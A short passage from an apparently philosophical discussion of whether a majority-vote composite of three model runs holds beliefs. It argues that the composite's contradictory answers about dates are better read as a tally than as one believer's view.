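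An interpretationist has a further reason to deny that the vote-counting composite has beliefs about these dates. Someone who treated it as a believer would wrongly predict from its first two answers that it would say yes to the third question, while someone who knew what the three samples said and how the program counts them would predict the answer correctly. The composite's answers therefore make more sense as a tally of three runs than as one believer's view. This reasoning applies only to questions on which the majorities conflict. The same system might answer consistently about the bridge's length and cost, and its contradiction about dates is no better evidence that it lacks beliefs about those subjects than a similar contradiction would be for a person.
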